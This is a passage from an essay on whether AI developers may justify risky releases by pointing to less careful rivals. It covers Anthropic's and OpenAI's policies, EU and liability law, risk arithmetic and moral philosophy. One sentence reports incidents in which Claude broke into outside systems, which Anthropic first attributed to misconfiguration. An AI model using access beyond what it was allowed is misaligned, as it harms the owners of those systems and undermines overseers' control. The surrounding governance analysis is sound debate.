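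Mowshowitz objects to the comparison itself because "reality does not grade on a curve". Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had said that if all of Anthropic's competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, the company was committed to doing as well or better. Mowshowitz describes this as a promise to be as responsible as the least responsible major rival. That is harsher than what Kaplan said, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to do much better in practice. But one careless competitor would release Anthropic from Kaplan's promise, and people usually make the comparative argument because of such a competitor.

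His objection is strongest when the absolute risk is high. A model with a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe is still extremely dangerous, even if the worst model on the market has a 5% chance. If every model's chance is one in a million, being slightly safer than the worst is probably good enough. Anthropic partly accepts this in its policy. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited, but it doesn't promise to hold the model back.

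### What the law allows

The EU AI Act leaves it unclear whether a developer may measure its model's risk against its competitors'. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the act. But according to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 of the code appears to allow comparison with open models when a developer is deciding how well to protect its own model from theft. That makes sense, because protecting a model's weights achieves little if anyone can legally download an equally capable model.

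Markus Anderljung and his co-authors find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety measures, such as filters or training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, so the text itself is probably unclear. The case for allowing this comparison is also weaker, since a second misaligned model adds to the danger from the first.

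Developers have begun to separate their legal compliance documents from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company that relaxes its voluntary policy because of a rival must still meet its legal requirements.

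Courts may be less receptive than regulators to the argument that a rival would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise none would be. By analogy, two AI companies whose models both helped cause a harm might not escape liability by arguing that it would have happened without their own model, though Williams and colleagues haven't done a full legal analysis.

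A developer that lowers an existing safeguard may be in a worse legal position than one that never had it, because it can't easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable. If OpenAI used the clause that lets it lower its safeguards, it would have to announce the change, and anyone who later sued could use the announcement to show that the company had known about the risk.

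## Whether the argument can justify almost any release

To use the comparative argument, a developer has to show that its model is less dangerous than a rival's and that releasing it will remove enough of the rival's risk, but not that its own model is safe enough to release. Suppose the developer's model has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 60% chance, and the release would completely replace the rival's model. The total risk would fall from 60% to 30%, so by this argument the developer should release its model, although no regulator would let an airline or a drug company take a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe.

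The argument can justify a release that only partly replaces the rival's model. In this table, the careful developer's model is always half as dangerous as the rival's, the two fail independently, and there is no race effect.

| Careful developer's chance | Rival's chance | Displacement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 50% |
| 3% | 6% | 48% |
| 30% | 60% | 29% |
| 45% | 90% | 9% |

The more dangerous both models are, the less displacement the developer needs to justify a release. If the rival's model will probably cause a catastrophe anyway, a second dangerous model adds little to the total risk, because most of the catastrophes it could cause would happen in cases where the rival's model causes one too. In the last row, the developer could justify releasing a model with a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe because it would remove a tenth of the rival's risk, lowering the total from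 90% to just under 90%.

The developer can also use the argument again for every new model. Suppose its first model has a 0.5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 1% risk, and both risks double with each generation. If the careful developer's model completely replaces the rival's every time, the developer is right to release all of its first seven models, the last of which has a 32% risk. The chance that at least one of the seven causes a catastrophe is about 51%. With the rival's seven models, it would have been about 82%, so each release reduced the risk, but the developer never had a reason to stop.

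People who accept the argument can reply that it gives the right answer in all these cases. If the 30% model and the 60% model really are the only choices, a developer that allows the 60% model to avoid releasing a dangerous model itself has done something terrible. That is a good reply, but a developer facing those numbers ought to be looking for a way to avoid both models, and the argument gives it no reason to look. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic, that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

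### Everyone has a worse rival

A developer can use the argument whenever it has a rival that looks less safe. Even DeepSeek, ranked eighth of nine in the Future of Life Institute's index, can point to a company below it.

Founders have used the same reasoning to start companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit. Musk has since said that he helped found it because he thought Larry Page, Google's co-founder, cared too little about AI safety.

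Six years later, some OpenAI staff reached a similar conclusion about their own company. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* reports that they left to found Anthropic, with a renewed focus on safety, after OpenAI took Microsoft's money and stopped sharing its technology openly.

Musk came to distrust both OpenAI and Google. He set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April he said that a "maximum truth-seeking AI" might be the best path to safety, because an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, who are an interesting part of it.

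The three companies can't all be the most careful. If the index is right, two of the founders' narrower claims are still true, since it ranks Anthropic above OpenAI and OpenAI slightly above Google DeepMind, while it gives xAI a failing grade. But even the founders who were right about their rivals added another competitor to the race that had worried them.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI before it did. The promise follows from the comparative argument, which implies that a less safe developer should give way to a safer one. OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked it. The company can always judge that a rival isn't close enough or careful enough, and the same judgement lets a company justify continuing to race.

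### When the rival is a country

Governments use the argument too, and companies use it on their behalf. In November, KTVU reports, Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. That same month China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. From Beijing's perspective, the United States is the rival that nobody should trust with a monopoly.

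This version of the argument changes what "safer" means. People worried about a careless company fear an AI that nobody controls, but people worried about a dictatorship mostly fear one that does what the dictator wants. A misaligned model is just as dangerous if a democracy built it. So the case for releasing a model of unconfirmed alignment depends heavily on how bad the other country's success would be.

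Suppose a developer in a democracy can launch a powerful model now, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, or spend another year on safety and cut that to 10%. If it waits, there is a 30% chance that an authoritarian rival launches first, with a model that also has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Count the developer's own success as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. Launching now is worth 0.8. If the rival's success is worth 0.5, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.75, and the developer should launch. If the rival's success is worth 0.8, waiting is worth about 0.82 and the developer should wait.

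If someone is hostile enough to the rival, there is again no upper limit on the risk the argument can justify. Someone who is certain that the rival will otherwise win, and thinks that would be as bad as a catastrophe, should by this reasoning release a model with a 99% chance of causing one.

A country can also slow a rival down without releasing anything. Amodei supports controls on exporting advanced chips, which OpenAI has stopped supporting, according to Mowshowitz. To the extent that these controls work, they weaken the claim that a country must build powerful AI first to keep an authoritarian state from doing so.

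### A duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he published an essay on LessWrong about how the company's leaders defend their work, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He notes that the leaders of AI companies regularly admit to a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the technology from being built but can build it more safely than their competitors.

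Soares doesn't claim to know whether that is wrong, but he is confident that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

A weakness in the first premise is that a developer making the comparative argument treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed. A leading AI company has more power over that behaviour than almost anyone outside government, because it can testify, lobby and warn the public. If it works against binding limits, it helps create the emergency it then uses to excuse the release.

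Soares doesn't think Anthropic is doing enough. In September the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about Amodei's January essay, in which Amodei warned of the dangers but criticised people who spoke about them too plainly.

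Amodei doesn't appear to have answered Soares directly, but he had already given much of the likely defence in his October reply to Nathan Calvin. Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular. It had also recently given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, which is worth about $1 trillion, the gift is worth about $50 billion.

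Amodei went further in his November essay, though he didn't present it as a reply to Soares. He called for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking the training or release of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, describes these proposals as part of a five-part plan for legislation. A company that wanted to keep using its rivals as an excuse would be unlikely to ask the government to restrain them.

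However, Calvin says Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden much of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thinks passing it might have been no better than passing nothing. Anthropic also told Congress that the incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but later backed away from that claim. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled both the bill and its statement to Congress better.

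Soares's duty is hard to enforce as he states it, because nobody could prove that they had done everything in their power. Under a more modest version, a developer that cites careless rivals would have to support rules that would bind them, and accept the same rules itself. Amodei's November proposals do well on that test, and the leaked bill does badly. Anthropic's lobbying once Congress is considering an actual text will be better evidence than either.

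### Being paid to race

Soares also asks whether earning billions of dollars along the way changes the moral equation. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees are now millionaires. A release that lowers the total risk does so just as much when the developer gets rich. But nearly every number in the risk calculation is a guess, and the people guessing get rich if the answer is to release.

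Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote when he left that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. He was also writing about himself and society at large, and he mentioned no particular decision in the passage, so it shows that the pressure exists but not what it has changed.

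Amodei partly answers this in his January essay, where he wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge makes simple greed a less likely explanation for their choices, but it doesn't remove the wish to win or to have influence. A former employee quoted by The Week says many of the staff think it is responsible for the company to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI to benefit everyone. People who are sure of their own good intentions can misjudge a rival at least as badly as people motivated by money.

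OpenAI's history suggests that early limits on the profit motive may not last. In 2015 it promised to work without needing to make a financial return. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money, with its first investors' profits capped at 100 times their stake. It removed the cap in 2025.

### The promise to stop

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely is a limit of sorts.

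Amodei has promised to stop if he decides that nobody can build AI safely. In that case, Chinese developers would presumably carry on, and probably with less care than Anthropic, so the comparative argument could still favour going ahead. By promising to stop even then, he accepts that some risks are too high to take, however bad the rival is, which may be more than he meant to concede.

But he doesn't say how high, or what evidence would convince him, and he and his colleagues would be the judges. The promise is also about AI in general, so he could keep believing that AI can be built safely while his company released a model that wasn't safe. In Karnofsky's grey zone, his belief might never be clearly tested.

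### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Philosophers have argued about this excuse for decades. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a newly qualified chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague offers to get him work in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research with greater zeal.

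If only the consequences matter, George should obviously take the job. Bernard Williams thought this conclusion was wrong and reached much too quickly. In his view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. A theory that tells George to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone worse would take his place treats him only as a means of producing good results.

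The careful developer resembles George if he takes the job, except that George would make things better mainly by working slowly. A developer near the frontier works as fast as it can, hires the best people and trains the most capable models it can afford, and claims only that its models are less likely than a rival's to cause harm by accident. The older chemist's argument would have sounded stranger if George had been planning to do the research faster than the zealot.

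Bernard Williams's view is weakest when a great deal depends on the choice. If George's refusal would certainly lead to thousands of deaths, most people would think the victims matter more than his discomfort. A developer that knew its release would cut the risk from 60% to 30% could make the same argument. But the developer doesn't know this, and George had only his colleague's word that he "happened to know" who would get the job.

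In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in his title. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the second, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but every bandit can say he made no noticeable difference to anyone. Glover argues that each bandit has still done his share of the harm, even if no villager can feel the loss of one bean.

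The bandits' excuse, that taking one bean does little harm, is close to the claim that "our model adds little to existing risk". Each developer measures its own small addition and finds it acceptable, but the additions together can create a large risk. Glover took the "someone else will" excuse seriously, but thought that people who use it tend to overlook indirect effects, such as the example they set to others. The race effect is one such effect.

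Derek Parfit considered a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it harms no one itself.

Some courts have reached a similar conclusion in cases like that of the five asbestos mines. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, but some drop that test when it would let every owner escape liability. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could be treated the same way, for example if several models helped someone make sexual images of a person without that person's consent.

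These cases count more strongly against a developer that claims to add little risk than against one that claims to reduce it, because none of the five asbestos mines made anybody safer. A developer that claims to reduce risk is more like someone who opens a sixth mine with better masks, hoping that miners will leave the other five. If this works, fewer miners will fall ill. But when one of its own miners does, a court will ask whether the masks were good enough, and worse conditions at the other mines won't be much of a defence.

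### Staying or quitting

Employees face George's choice more literally than companies do. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has criticised the view that anyone worried about AI must stop working on it even if everyone else carries on, which he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he expects much of the remaining hope to lie with companies whose leaders and staff take alignment seriously, and there will be fewer such companies if everyone who is worried has left.

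Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop, and tell everyone else to stop too. He allows that there could be an exception, but only for an extremely good reason. In his summary of the dispute, Alexander thinks stopping alone makes sense only under certain assumptions, such as that alignment is close to hopeless in a race.

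Alexander is right that a rule which binds only the people who accept it will remove exactly those people from the company. This is a serious loss and the best reason to stay. But an employee can stay and still oppose a particular release, and one who stays to make the company more careful has to be willing to object at some point. A reason for going ahead that works equally well for a 2% risk and a 45% risk gives that employee no grounds to object.

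### Lesser evils and people who never agreed

Most people accept that it is sometimes right to cause a harm to prevent a much larger one. In Philippa Foot's example, the driver of a runaway tram may steer it away from five people and towards one. The usual conditions are that the harm avoided is much greater, that no better option exists, and that the person choosing did not create the emergency. A developer that releases a model with a 9% risk because the rival's has 10% fails the first condition, and one that ignores the option of releasing only to selected customers may fail the second. Soares and Anthropic disagree about whether AI companies helped to create the emergency.

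The person on the trolley's other track never agreed to die, and the public hasn't agreed to a 30% chance of catastrophe. But consent matters less if the choice makes every bystander safer. In the example with full replacement, the same people face a 60% chance of catastrophe if the developer holds back and a 30% chance if it releases, so each would presumably choose release. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient for much the same reason.

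The surgeon, however, may do so only because the patient can't answer, and would have to ask a patient who was awake. AI companies have been making versions of the comparative argument since 2015, so there has been plenty of time to ask voters and legislators whether they want the 30% model, the 60% model or neither. Charlie Warzel, writing in *The Atlantic* and quoted in *The Week*, similarly accuses the industry's leaders of treating AI progress as unstoppable when people are still free to reject it.

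### What could stop a release

The simplest addition to the argument would be a ceiling on absolute risk, above which the developer would not release the model, whatever its rivals did. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended something like this in *Responsible Scaling*, its critique of an early version of Anthropic's policy. It wanted limits that outsiders could verify, based on how much risk of mass death other industries tolerate, and thought they should probably be lower than Anthropic's thresholds at the time.

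Existing limits of this kind are strict. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit tightened in proportion to the death toll, it would be 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths. A model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe on that scale over four years has a risk of about 0.5% a year, which is 500 times that limit.

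A ceiling on risk deals with the objection directly, since it would block both the 30% model and the 45% one. But it binds only the developer that adopts it. If that developer withholds the 30% model and the rival ignores the warning and releases its own, the world faces a 60% risk. Holding back would be the better choice only if it had a better than even chance of stopping the rival.

Karnofsky doubts that a pause would persuade anyone, but he is discussing the grey zone, where a developer has no compelling evidence to show. A developer that believed its model had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe would presumably have alarming evidence, and others might well listen. A high ceiling on risk, of perhaps 5% or 10%, therefore avoids his objection better than a strict one. It would still allow the comparative argument for smaller risks, but rule it out where its results are hardest to accept.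 However, a developer can't measure absolute risk precisely enough to know when it has reached 5%, and one that wants to release will be tempted to estimate a figure just below the ceiling.

Before training a model, a company could also publish which rival it expects to release a comparable one, by what date, how many of that rival's customers it expects to win, and what would change its mind. Others could check these predictions, since release dates and market shares are much easier to observe than dangerous abilities. If the rival's model came out a year late and the rival kept its customers, the company would deserve less trust the next time it made the argument.

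This would expose a developer that exaggerates how unsafe its rivals are. It wouldn't limit which releases the argument can justify, because the predictions about the 60% model might all come true. To set a limit, the developer would also have to name the results that would make it hold back its own model. Most safety frameworks avoid doing so with phrases like "may consider". Amodei could likewise name the results that would make him act on his promise to stop.

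Developers could be required to admit publicly when they rely on the argument, as METR proposed in 2023 and OpenAI's clause on rivals partly requires. Few chief executives would want to announce that they were releasing a model with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a government that heard this might intervene. Publicity would therefore work best in the most extreme cases and less well against small increases in risk. Williams and colleagues expect the public to react more slowly if risk rises gradually, and readers soon stop paying attention to an admission that appears in every model's documentation, much as they do with the risk warnings in a prospectus.

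Hannah Arendt saw another reason to insist on the admission. In 1964 she wrote about officials who had kept their posts under the Nazis and later said that worse people would have replaced them. She complained that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. A developer will find that harder to forget if, with every release, it has to say that its model is dangerous and explain why it is going ahead anyway.

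Letting outsiders decide instead of the company would reduce the bias in its comparison with rivals, but evaluators who asked only whether the release lowers total risk would approve the 30% model as well. They would need the authority to refuse it, and preferably to refuse the rival's too. A regulator with power over both companies doesn't need the comparative argument, because it can keep both models off the market without putting the careful developer at a disadvantage. Amodei's proposal to block models that aren't safe enough would give American regulators that power over American companies, but they couldn't use it on a model built in China. The United States could therefore still make the argument on behalf of its whole industry, and China could do the same.
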